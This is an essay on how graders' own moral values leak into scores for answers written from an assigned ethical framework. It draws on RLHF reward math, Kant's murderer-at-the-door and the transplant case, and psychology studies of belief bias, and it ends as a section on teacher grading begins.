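# How Graders' Own Values Bias Scores for Answers Written from an Assigned Moral Standpoint

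## How answers from an assigned moral standpoint are graded and used in training

A language model learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Users can ask it for moral advice in its own voice or tell it which standpoint to reason from. For example, they might ask it to answer as a Kantian, who asks what duty requires and what no one may ever do, as a utilitarian, who asks which action produces the most good, or as a member of a religious tradition. The standpoint they name is the assigned framework. An answer's faithfulness is how well it follows from that framework, whatever the reader thinks of the framework or the conclusion. Developers who want models to improve at this task need people or automated systems to score the answers, and they use the scores to guide training. These graders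 have moral leanings of their own, which can affect the scores.

### Answering within a framework

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) includes a scenario in which the answer depends on the framework. A soldier in a war zone must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy combatant who cannot fight now but soon will. In the dataset, the utilitarian answer is to kill him. The answer is not to kill him under both deontology (the family of duty-based theories that includes Kant's) and virtue ethics, which is concerned with what an action shows about a person's character. In another scenario, all three frameworks favour a police officer shooting an armed abuser who is threatening to kill his victim and ignores orders to drop the weapon.

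*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "steerably pluralistic" if it can answer from whichever standpoint the user names. Given a question and an attribute, which may be a value, a culture or a school of thought, the model must produce a response that "is consistent with, or follows from" the attribute. A change in the output is not enough. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats fidelity to the specified perspective as the criterion, and notes that a model can react to an instruction without representing that perspective properly. For example, a model told to answer as a Kantian might add the words "duty" and "dignity" to the advice it would have given anyway, without any Kantian reasoning.

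People want such models because they hold different reasonable moral views but use the same few systems. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model fitted so heavily to one outlook that nobody can steer it to another is of little use to people who do not share that outlook. They cite evidence that the perspectives of many language models skew male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result of fitting everyone to one set of preferences a "Silicon Valley default". A religious user who wants to know what her tradition requires gains little from a secular utilitarian's answer. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that steering can reduce a broadly defined standpoint to a stereotype, and that developers must decide which standpoints they will not let a model adopt.

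Scoring these answers is harder than scoring mathematics, where a program can often check the result. *MoReBench* (2025), a test set of 1,000 moral scenarios, starts from the observation that a dilemma allows several defensible conclusions. Naming a framework reduces their number, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a hard case may sometimes have only one answer faithful to a particular ethical framework.

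An and Du built a training method on roughly that assumption. For 680 scenarios with two options each, they recorded which option each framework favours. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, giving it 3 points for choosing the favoured option, minus 1 for the other and minus 3 for no clear decision, with up to 2 more for using the framework's vocabulary. The recorded choices serve as an answer key, but they came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which An and Du prompted to reason within each framework and pick an option. The key therefore reflects one model's interpretation of the frameworks. A utilitarian, for example, could defend sparing the combatant by considering the consequences of wars in which soldiers kill the wounded. The key also doesn't measure the quality of the argument, which matters to a user who asked for Kantian reasoning and not just a Kantian verdict.

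### Three kinds of grader

When there is no answer key, a grader has to judge the answers, and three kinds of grader are in common use. The oldest is the human rater, who typically reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The dataset records only which answer won, not how close the decision was or why the rater made it. If raters are asked to pick the more faithfully utilitarian answer, the dataset therefore can't show whether a rater chose on that basis or picked the answer she found less repugnant.

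An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. It gives its verdict in words or numbers, often after writing out its reasoning. In *MoReBench*, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least twenty criteria for each scenario, and an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Low price is a large part of the appeal of AI judges. When *MoReBench* compared candidate judges with human experts, the open model GPT-oss-120b matched the experts' labels almost as well as GPT-5 did and cost $1.91, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5.

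A reward model gives each answer a single score and no explanation. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a score, then fitting the model to a large set of comparisons (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The comparisons may come from ordinary raters, experts or an AI judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. The score is therefore a proxy for those judgments and does not measure quality on an absolute scale.

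### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train a text-completing model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. They then have it write two answers to each of many prompts, and a rater chooses between them. They fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, the assistant, here called the answering model, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the answering model to make high-scoring text more likely.

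The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards and doesn't change if both increase by ten.

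Suppose two answers to the case of the wounded combatant both argue in utilitarian terms, A for sparing him and B for killing him, and 60 of 100 raters choose A. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward gap that reproduces them is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Fitting finds this gap by minimizing the average loss, where the loss for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. With equal rewards, the loss for each choice is ln 2, or 0.693. With a gap of 0.41, the loss is 0.511 for each of the 60 choices of A and 0.916 for each of the 40 choices of B. The average is then 0.673, the lowest any gap can produce.

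In practice, a reward model is trained on many pairs of answers, with few judgments on each, and learns which features of a text tend to go with winning. If answers with merciful conclusions tend to win, the model learns to reward such conclusions.

The final stage can enlarge such a gap. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the model that this stage aims at, and in practice only approximates, in a form equivalent to

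P_after(y | x) = P_before(y | x) × exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets how far training can move the model from its starting point. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A or B. With β at 1, training makes A 1.5 times as likely as B, which matches the raters' 60–40 split. With β at 5, the factor is 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. When the model writes one of the two answers, it then writes A 88% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred A.

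Some developers have an AI judge supply the reward directly, without a separate reward model. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used this method at Google DeepMind with assigned moral frameworks. They drew 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and paired each with five frameworks. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, had to resolve each dilemma "strictly through" the framework named in the prompt. It wrote eight answers per prompt, then judged every pair of them in both orders, making 56 judgments per prompt. A preference that reversed when the order reversed counted as a tie. A variant of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties converted these results into a strength for each answer. Training favoured answers whose strength, after a penalty for length, exceeded the average of the other seven.

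The judge's instructions list fifteen aspects of argument quality, including whether the premises are "rationally worthy of belief" and whether the audience would accept the arguments and framing. None of the fifteen is whether the argument is faithful to the assigned framework. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues set out to reward good argument, so they had no need to include it. Still, a judge that favors another moral view might reject a premise that a Kantian takes as settled, and so mark down a faithful answer while following its instructions exactly. Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, Kantian vocabulary in the answers to Kantian prompts fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. This is weak evidence that the answers became less faithful, since an argument can stay Kantian with fewer of Kant's terms, and no human evaluated the arguments.

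### Default values and two kinds of leakage

Default values are the moral leanings that a person or model shows when no framework is assigned. People differ in their default values. For example, An and Du took their 680 scenarios from the part of an earlier dataset, MoralChoice, in which human annotators had disagreed about which action was better.

Models also favour some moral frameworks over others. An and Du tested Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning, using dilemmas on which the frameworks disagree and a prompt that named no framework. They scored how closely its choices matched each framework, with the three scores summing to one. Virtue ethics scored 0.586 and the other two 0.207 each. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the options, so any labelling errors would affect these scores, but the lean is large. Training the model towards utilitarianism changed this lean, raising that framework's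 score from 0.207 to 0.964.

Models' scores also vary with the framework they are assigned. In a companion set of 150 examples, *MoReBench* tested models on reasoning within five named theories. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, against 58.0% on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% on Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from bargains among self-interested people. *MoReBench* interprets this gap as partiality. It could equally reflect unequal familiarity, because the academic literature covers the first two theories more, and average scores cannot distinguish bias against a theory from poor knowledge of it.

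Developers give models some of their default values deliberately. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, including honesty and care for everyone with a stake in the outcome, and the company uses it in training. Instructions can change many of the behaviours it describes. For instance, a business that runs debate practice can switch off the balanced treatment of controversial topics. Claude should also make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks, so it may argue as a Kantian. Askell and colleagues concede that their intention for Claude's ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". A statement of intentions cannot settle whether a model with such values can set them aside when it argues, or when it marks another model's argument. A similar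 question applies to reward models, which start out as language models and, as Christian and colleagues found, keep some of their original leanings.

Default values can distort training at two points. Answerer leakage occurs when the answering model's default values shape an answer that should follow the assigned framework. For example, a model with a strong aversion to killing, told to reason as a utilitarian about the wounded combatant, may list the consequences correctly but weigh them to favor sparing him. Grader leakage occurs when the grader's default values change a faithfulness score although the answer is no more or less faithful. If answers A and B follow equally well from utilitarianism, but 60 of 100 raters choose A because more of them would spare the man themselves, the reward gap is 0.41 when it should be zero. The whole gap is grader leakage, but the recorded choices would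 look the same if the raters had preferred A for being more faithful.

The leanings behind the two errors may coincide or conflict. Human raters may judge killing more or less harshly than the model whose answers they read. In the DeepMind experiment, the same model wrote and judged the arguments, so one leaning could affect both, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their judge may favour answers that look familiar to it. In both cases, the answering model learns only from the score. If the grader's own moral view affects that score, training may teach the model that view as well as faithfulness to the assigned standpoint.

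## Faithfulness, agreement and sympathetic reading

A high faithfulness score can mean that an answer follows closely from the assigned framework, or that the grader liked where it ended up. Writing the score as a sum separates the two:

S = F + λA + e

S is the score a grader gives an answer. F is the answer's faithfulness to the assigned framework, A is how close the answer comes to the grader's default values, and e is random error, such as a lapse of attention. The weight λ sets how much A adds to the score. F is the same for every grader who reads the answer, but A depends on the grader's values.

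Grader leakage means that λ is above zero, so S rises with A even when F is fixed. High scores for answers the grader agrees with are not enough to show leakage. A committed utilitarian grading utilitarian answers will often agree with the faithful ones, so her scores would rise with A even if λ were zero. A grader could also have a negative λ if she worries so much about bias that she marks down answers she agrees with.

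When a grader compares two answers, the gap between their scores is the gap in faithfulness plus λ times the gap in closeness, give or take some noise. The 60–40 vote for sparing the wounded combatant implied leakage of 0.41, assuming both answers were equally faithful. If the answer in favour of killing him were instead more faithful by 0.5 on the same scale, raters with no leakage would choose it 62% of the time, but raters with leakage of 0.41 against it would choose it only 52% of the time. If it were more faithful by only 0.3, the same leakage would make the less faithful answer win, with 53% of the choices. Leakage of a given size is therefore most likely to change which answer wins when the two are close in faithfulness.

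The formula simplifies a lot. λ may vary by topic, and F may not be a single number when scholars disagree about what a framework requires.

### Errors that resemble leakage

A grader who is lenient in general adds the same amount to every score, so her bias cancels when she compares two answers. A grader who is generous only towards conclusions she likes is showing leakage.

A grader who doesn't understand the framework will misjudge faithfulness. Someone who thinks that utilitarians count only their own happiness will mark a selfish answer too high, whether or not she approves of selfishness. Teaching her the theory would fix this error, but it would not help a grader who knows the theory well and dislikes its conclusions. The two errors can also combine, since a grader who doesn't know what a Kantian would say about a case may substitute what seems right to her.

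An AI judge may also favour text that resembles its own writing, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues feared theirs might. A developer can check for this by rewording an answer while keeping its argument and conclusion. If the score changes, the judge is responding to style. To check for leakage, the developer can compare two equally faithful answers that are written in the same style but reach opposite conclusions. Leakage would appear as a difference between their scores.

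A developer may also set a limit on harmful advice, such as a rule that no answer should contain usable instructions for killing someone, whichever framework the user names. Graders who apply that limit will lower some scores for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. This is not leakage as long as the developer states the limit openly, applies it to every framework and records it separately from faithfulness. The limit becomes a problem when a grader presents it as a claim about the framework, for instance by writing that no true utilitarian would give such advice.

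### Kant on lying to a murderer

All of this assumes that someone can judge how faithful an answer is, which is not obvious for a philosopher as disputed as Kant. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked the view, which he attributed to "a German philosopher", that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is pursuing has hidden in our house. Kant defended the view in a reply the same year.

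In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant considers someone who cannot avoid answering a murderer's question with yes or no. He argues that a false answer does not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force a reply, but does wrong people in general, because it weakens the trust in declarations on which all contracts depend. Truthfulness in declarations is therefore an unconditional duty, whatever harm follows. Kant adds that a liar must answer for unforeseen results. If you say that your friend is out, and he has slipped away without your knowing and meets the murderer in the street, you are to blame for his death. Had you told the truth, no court could fault you.

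Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that other parts of Kant's theory leave more room for lying to the murderer. One version of the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, is the Formula of Universal Law, which forbids acting on a principle that you could not also will as a law for everyone. On Korsgaard's interpretation, a principle fails this test if universal practice would stop the action from achieving its purpose. Borrowing money on a false promise fails, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the promise. Lying to the murderer passes if he has concealed his purpose. He assumes you don't know he is a murderer, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers.

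On Korsgaard's reading, however, the Formula of Humanity forbids every lie. The formula requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. She takes this to rule out any action that the other person could not possibly agree to, and nobody can agree to a deception while being deceived by it.

Korsgaard gives the two formulas different roles, following John Rawls's distinction between principles for a just society and principles for coping with injustice. The Formula of Humanity sets the ideal for ordinary life. Someone may depart from it when living up to it would make her a tool of evil, but she may never violate the Formula of Universal Law. Korsgaard says this modifies Kant's views. She also thinks a person of good character would tell the lie.

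Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, resists attempts to soften Kant's 1797 essay. Some interpreters appeal to Kant's early lectures, which allowed untruths in extreme cases. Timmermann replies that Kant's theory changed, and that by the 1790s he regarded truthfulness as an absolute duty to oneself. The essay makes a further argument, which belongs to the philosophy of law rather than ethics. Kantians were already divided before Kant joined the debate. Timmermann quotes an anonymous Kantian who held that you must deny that the fugitive is in the room, but reported that other Kantians believed the opposite.

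Whether an answer is faithful therefore depends on what the user asked for. If she asked for the position of the 1797 essay, the answer has to be that the householder may not lie, though he may keep silent if he can. If she asked for "a Kantian", at least two answers are faithful. One is that he may not lie, for Kant's reasons. The other is that he may, for Korsgaard's reasons, ideally with an acknowledgment that this revises Kant.

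Under either request, an answer fails if it weighs the friend's life against one small falsehood and decides that the life matters more, since that is a calculation of consequences. An answer also fails if it attributes to Kant the idea that the murderer has no right to the truth, a principle that Constant proposed and Kant rejected. Even an answer that reaches the strict verdict can be unfaithful if it defends that verdict by saying that honesty usually works out best.

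A grader who finds it monstrous to give up the friend may score Korsgaard's answer above the strict one because, she says, it shows a deeper grasp of Kant. She could be right, because that answer deals with more of the theory. One way to find out is to see whether she accepts the same argument when she dislikes its conclusion. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find people who meet his criteria for a gift. Her argument implies that you may lie to him to get money, since he, like the murderer, has concealed his purpose. Korsgaard accepts this result but denies that there is any good reason to tell the lie. A grader who praises the argument about the murderer but calls it un-Kantian when it concerns the philanthropist is probably following her sympathies.

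Sympathy can also make a grader less careful. Korsgaard's argument from Universal Law works only if the murderer hides his intentions, but Timmermann points out that the murderer in the traditional example arrives with his weapon drawn. For a murderer who announces his purpose and forces an answer, Korsgaard relies on a separate argument, that a lie can be a form of self-defence. If an answer applies the Universal Law argument to an openly armed murderer, a grader who welcomes the conclusion may miss the mistake.

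Readers can still separate faithfulness from agreement. Timmermann, for example, calls Kant's argument about contracts "woefully inadequate philosophically" but maintains that it is the argument Kant gave.

### Killing one patient to save five

Act utilitarianism judges each act by its own consequences. It is a narrower framework than Kantian ethics, so it should leave less to interpretation.

The standard case against classical utilitarianism is Transplant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents in its entry on consequentialism, the family of theories that judge by results. Five patients will each die without a new organ. A sixth person, in hospital for routine tests, has compatible tissue, and a surgeon could kill him and save all five. The surgeon knows with high probability that the recipients will recover fully and that nobody will learn where the organs came from. Classical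 utilitarianism then implies that it would be wrong not to operate. Some utilitarians accept this conclusion, arguing that our intuitions evolved for normal situations and are no guide to one this strange.

Many others look for a softer answer, and a grader has to decide which of these answers still count as act utilitarian. An answer that appeals to side effects does, since if people found out, some would avoid hospitals and die of treatable illnesses. Suppose that discovery would lead to 1,000 such deaths. The operation saves a net four lives, so, counting lives alone, it does more good than harm only if the chance of discovery is below 0.4%. When the prompt doesn't mention secrecy, an act utilitarian can reasonably refuse to operate, and can point out that a whole surgical team would have to keep quiet. Even a "high probability" of secrecy leaves room for this reply, because a 1% chance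 of discovery would mean ten deaths on average. But if the prompt rules out discovery, an answer that still relies on lost trust has changed the case.

An answer that appeals to rules relies on rule utilitarianism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Rule utilitarians can condemn the surgeon because doctors with permission to kill for organs would make mistakes and frighten patients away. Act utilitarians standardly object that other doctors' mistakes don't make this act wrong when this doctor knows that he is not making one. Condemning the operation on rule-utilitarian grounds may be good utilitarian reasoning, and it fits a prompt for "a utilitarian" but not a prompt for an act utilitarian.

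Two other proposals change what counts as good. Some consequentialists say that a killing is worse than a death from illness, so one killing could outweigh five deaths. Critics respond with a version in which the five are dying because someone tried to murder them. Their deaths would then be five killings, so on this view the surgeon should still operate. Other consequentialists let the surgeon give extra weight to killings he commits himself, but that fails if he wounded the five. Both are serious positions, but an answer based on either is no longer classical act utilitarianism.

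An act utilitarian can soften the answer by distinguishing what makes an act right from how people should decide. She can say that this operation would be right, but that doctors should be trained never to consider such operations, because a doctor who tried to calculate the consequences on the ward would get them wrong. This answer sounds humane and is entirely faithful to the theory. Unlike the rule utilitarian's answer, it concedes that the operation would be right.

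A grader's sympathies can affect how she applies each of these distinctions without being noticed. If she is horrified by the killing, she may treat an answer about lost trust as realistic when the prompt has excluded discovery, or accept a 1% chance without asking where the figure came from. She may describe the move to rules as "a sophisticated utilitarian analysis". Each of these judgments would be fair for some prompt, so to tell whether it is fair here, one has to compare the answer with what the prompt stipulated and which theory it named.

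### The objection from charity

A defender of these graders could say that they are doing what good interpreters do:

1. Good interpretation is charitable.
2. To read a view charitably is to read it as plausible.
3. An interpreter can judge plausibility only by her own lights.
4. So a grader who favours the reading closest to her own values is interpreting well, and a λ above zero is no error.

The first premise describes a common practice among historians of philosophy. Melamed (2013), in *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza*, quotes two Spinoza scholars, Edwin Curley and Gregory Walski, who hold that we should not attribute tremendously implausible views to great dead philosophers without fairly strong textual evidence. Kant considered it a duty of respect to look for some truth in another person's mistaken judgment, a point Korsgaard takes up.

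The third premise draws on the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagined an interpreter hearing a completely unknown language. She cannot tell what a speaker's sentences mean without knowing what he believes, or vice versa. In Davidson's solution, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, she assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, which in practice means true by her own judgment. If he makes the same sound whenever a rabbit runs past, she guesses that the sound is about rabbits, because that is what she would notice. She revises the guess as she hears more.

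Davidson's essay *Expressing Evaluations* (2004) extends this to values. To understand what someone wants, an interpreter must find that he cares about broadly the same things she does. Davidson calls this the only policy for understanding other people. If he is right, a grader cannot simply decide to leave her own values out.

The argument fails at its second premise, because "plausible" can mean two things. A reading can be coherent, meaning that its claims fit together and its conclusions follow from the framework's principles, or it can be close to what the reader already believes. Many people find the strict reading of Kant coherent but would never accept its conclusion. Charity based on coherence gives a grader reason not to accuse a Kantian of contradicting himself when his words can be read another way, but it gives her no reason to prefer a Kantian who would lie for his friend.

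Davidson's argument doesn't supply one either. The interpreter must match her values to the speaker's, but "not, of course, in all matters", and Davidson stresses that this differs from assuming agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls the slogan of maximizing agreement misleading. An interpreter should attribute beliefs she thinks are false whenever her knowledge of the speaker makes that more reasonable. Graders know a great deal about Kant, who wrote plainly that the duty of truthfulness holds in all circumstances.

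The shared values that Davidson's argument needs are also very basic. Lillehammer concludes in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that the argument supports convergence only on a limited range of values, roughly those a person must hold for us to see them as acting for reasons at all. Davidson himself expected people to go on disagreeing about fairness, justice and social welfare. Whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five is a question of that kind.

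Melamed adds a case in which an interpretation seems to have followed the interpreter's own opinion. In 1984 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that Spinoza's modes, the things that depend on his single substance, were tropes, which are particular instances of properties, such as the redness of one apple. His reason was that tropes "are nonsense". By 2001 Bennett had decided that tropes were fine, and he argued that Spinoza's modes were tropes. Spinoza's text had not changed since 1677. In terms of the formula, A rose while F stayed the same, and Bennett's interpretation changed with A.

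This looks like leakage in a single careful reader, but the example also partly supports the objection. Bennett had thought that the idea of tropes made no sense, not just that it was wrong, and a reader has a legitimate reason to avoid attributing nonsense to an author. When he changed his mind, he could consider a reading that he had excluded as incoherent. Judgments of coherence therefore depend partly on the reader, and two honest graders may differ over whether a premise is intelligible. It may be impossible to remove all influence of the grader's own outlook on F, and that influence will matter most for frameworks whose concepts seem strange to her.

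Charity is also appropriate when a framework conflicts with itself. If Korsgaard is right that two of Kant's formulas give different verdicts on the same lie, a Kantian has to reconcile them somehow, and the writer of an answer may choose the way they find most convincing. The writer has to settle on one reading, but a grader can give full marks to two readings that fit the framework equally well, and her own view of which is wiser shouldn't affect the score. So the objection justifies tolerating sympathetic readings that the framework supports, but not scoring them above equally faithful alternatives.

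### A grader with the opposite values

F is the same for all graders and A is not, so comparing how competent graders with opposite default values rank the same two answers can help to separate F from A.

In the wounded combatant example, the first group of raters, who would spare the man themselves, preferred the sparing answer by 60 to 40, a gap of 0.41. A second group, who would kill him, could compare the same two answers. If both groups know utilitarianism equally well and their values bias them equally in opposite directions, half the sum of the two gaps estimates the difference in faithfulness, and half the difference between them estimates the leakage. If the second group also prefers the sparing answer by 60 to 40, the whole 0.41 reflects a difference in faithfulness. If it prefers the killing answer by 60 to 40, the whole 0.41 is leakage and the answers are equally faithful. If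 it splits evenly, each accounts for about 0.2.

Agreement is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the values that divide the graders, especially when one of them dislikes the conclusion she ranked first. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is correct, because both graders may have learned the same mistaken account of Kant or share another preference, such as one for longer answers. Agreement on an easy pair is also little evidence about λ. If one answer is far more faithful, both graders will put it first even if their own values leak heavily into their scores. Pairs close in faithfulness are the informative ones, because even a modest λ can reverse their ranking.

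Disagreement has more possible causes. A single split may be due to chance, so the graders need to judge many pairs, as in a crossed experiment that varies both the graders' values and the answers' conclusions. If each grader consistently leans toward their own values, that suggests leakage, though it doesn't show whether it comes from both graders or only one, or which one.

Disagreement between graders can also mean that the framework, as worded in the prompt, does not settle the question. Suppose one grader believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong and another would perform the transplant. If the prompt specifies an act utilitarian and rules out any chance of discovery, both should rank the answer that recommends operating above the one that appeals to rules. If they don't, at least one of them is not grading faithfulness. The same is true of two graders who disagree about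 lying when the prompt specifies the position of Kant's 1797 essay. But if the prompt calls only for "a Kantian", they may split between the strict answer and Korsgaard's because each sincerely believes a different reading is right. A developer should then specify the version of Kant in the prompt and check whether the split remains.

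## Human raters and the pull of agreement

Timmermann can call one of Kant's arguments inadequate and still insist that Kant made it. A rater who scores hundreds of answers has to make the same distinction quickly, often on questions she feels strongly about. Psychologists have long studied a closely related skill, judging whether an argument works regardless of whether its conclusion is true. People often show belief bias, accepting arguments whose conclusions they believe and rejecting those whose conclusions they disbelieve.

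### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

The classic experiments are reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Like faithfulness, validity concerns what follows from a starting point, and someone can judge it while rejecting that starting point.

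If no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, then some addictive things are not cigarettes, which most people believe anyway. If instead no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are, then some cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is also valid, but most people don't believe its conclusion. Evans and colleagues made invalid versions by keeping the premises and reversing the order of the terms in the conclusion. They put most of the arguments into short prose passages, told students to assume that everything in the passage was true, and asked whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often students said that it did.

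| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

When the conclusion was believable, students in the first experiment accepted invalid arguments as often as valid ones. On average, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 65 percentage points, while validity raised it by only 19. In the second experiment, which controlled for the order of terms in the conclusion, the effects were almost equal, at 38.5 points for believability and 34.5 for validity. So the students could reason, but their beliefs also affected which arguments they accepted.

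Belief in the conclusion affected judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a conclusion they agree with uncritically and check the logic only when they disagree. Another explanation they offer is that students rated the "unbelievable" conclusions as only mildly unbelievable, so the urge to reject them was weaker than the urge to accept the believable ones. If the first explanation is right, a grader's most likely error is to miss a flaw in an answer she agrees with.

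The students' explanations are consistent with this account. In the second experiment, 29 of the 48 students who explained their reasoning accepted the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of those mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it mentioned both. Evans and colleagues caution that some explanations may be rationalizations of a decision the student had already made.

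The experiments by Evans and colleagues give no sign that firmer instructions helped much, as they might have if students had simply misunderstood the task. For the third experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that a conclusion must follow from the information given, "and this information only", and repeated the key sentence at the end. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 66% in the second experiment, which used milder wording. The two experiments also differed in other ways.

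### Arguments about politics

Readers of a political argument have to judge how strongly its premises support its conclusion. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) studied 152 paid participants in the United States, recruited through the website Prolific. Participants first rated eight claims, such as that abortion should be legal, on a seven-point scale from extremely false to extremely true. They then read one 75-word argument about each claim, four for and four against, and rated its quality on a six-point scale. Half of the arguments were good ones from public debate. A quarter were inconsistent, with a point for the other side in the middle, and a quarter relied on the endorsement of an authority, such as a politician.

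Participants did notice quality, rating good arguments on average 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority. But each step of agreement on the belief scale added about a third of a point, so ratings from people at opposite ends differed by 1.95 points. On these averages, someone with an extreme view on abortion would rate an inconsistent argument for her own side 1.16 points above a good argument for the other side.

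Belief raised the scores of good and bad arguments by about the same amount. This matches the formula S = F + λA + e with λ constant, but differs from what Evans and colleagues found for syllogisms.

In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) gave 112 participants a narrower question, telling them to base their ratings on how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Ratings differed by 1.2 points between the two ends of the belief scale, and good arguments scored 0.68 points above inconsistent ones. The belief effect was smaller than in 2024, though the designs differed in more than the instructions.

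Deans-Browne and Singmann also published three experiments in *Cognition*, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. In the second, half the participants rated the arguments before being asked about their beliefs, and the results were the same. The bias therefore did not arise because the belief question made people think their opinions were relevant. For the third, the researchers wrote inconsistent left-wing and right-wing arguments using essentially the same sentences, in a different order and with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave the higher rating to the version whose conclusion matched their politics. This result is the most convincing of the three, because the evidence in the two texts was nearly identical and could hardly explain the difference.

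The size of the belief effect relative to the quality effect varies between these studies. In the first *Cognition* experiment, the belief effect was about three times the quality effect. In the 2024 study it was about 1.3 times the largest quality effect, and in the 2025 study about 1.8 times. Little can be concluded from these ratios, because they depend on how bad the experimenters made the bad arguments and they compare people at opposite extremes, while most people fall somewhere in between.

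Some of the effect may not be an error. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point to a model by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior beliefs rightly affect how strong an argument seems. Someone who knows a lot about gun crime has reason to suspect that an argument for a conclusion she thinks false has left something out. This doesn't justify the same bias in a faithfulness grader, because her reasons for thinking utilitarianism false have no bearing on what utilitarianism implies. The political experiments may therefore overstate how much a grader's values would affect a faithfulness score, since some of what they measure is people using what they know.

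Strength of feeling matters as well. In *Confronting Core Issues* (*American Political Science Review*, 2024), Velez and Liu asked people to name a political issue they cared about deeply and give their position on it. OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 then wrote four arguments for that position and four against it. Participants also picked an issue they followed but had no strong opinion on, and GPT-3 wrote arguments on that too. In the second experiment, 1,313 people finished both waves, and 1,137 of them had usable arguments on the issue they cared about. They rated each argument's strength on a seven-point scale and its factual accuracy on a four-point scale.

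On the issue they cared about, participants rated the arguments for their own side 2.69 points stronger and 1.22 points more accurate than the opposing ones. On the other issue, the gaps were only 0.46 and 0.18. Velez and Liu had separate raters compare a sample of GPT-3's arguments with human-written ones. The opposing arguments did as well as the human ones and the supporting arguments did somewhat worse, so GPT-3 probably didn't cause the gaps by arguing badly for the other side. But those raters did not compare the two sides with each other, so the gaps may partly reflect real differences in quality, and people may care most about positions that have good arguments. Even so, real differences alone probably don't explain why the gap in strength was nearly six times as large on the issue people cared about.

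In their first experiment, Velez and Liu had 1,782 people write down their thoughts about arguments that supported or opposed their own side. About 9% of comments on supporting arguments rejected or belittled the argument, compared with 25% of comments on opposing ones. This fits Evans and colleagues' suggestion that people look harder for flaws in what they dislike.

Both experiments also varied the instructions. Some participants were told to "ignore any personal feelings or emotions" and concentrate on whether each statement was true. Others were told they need not worry about accuracy. In the second experiment, the instruction to ignore feelings raised strength ratings by 0.27 points. Even if the whole increase had been in ratings of opposing arguments, it would have closed only a tenth of the gap. But the instruction introduced the thought-listing task, which came before the ratings,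 so this is an indirect test of telling raters to be fair.

### Teachers grading students

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, and their ratings had few consequences. The evidence about teachers, who grade as part of their job, is more reassuring.

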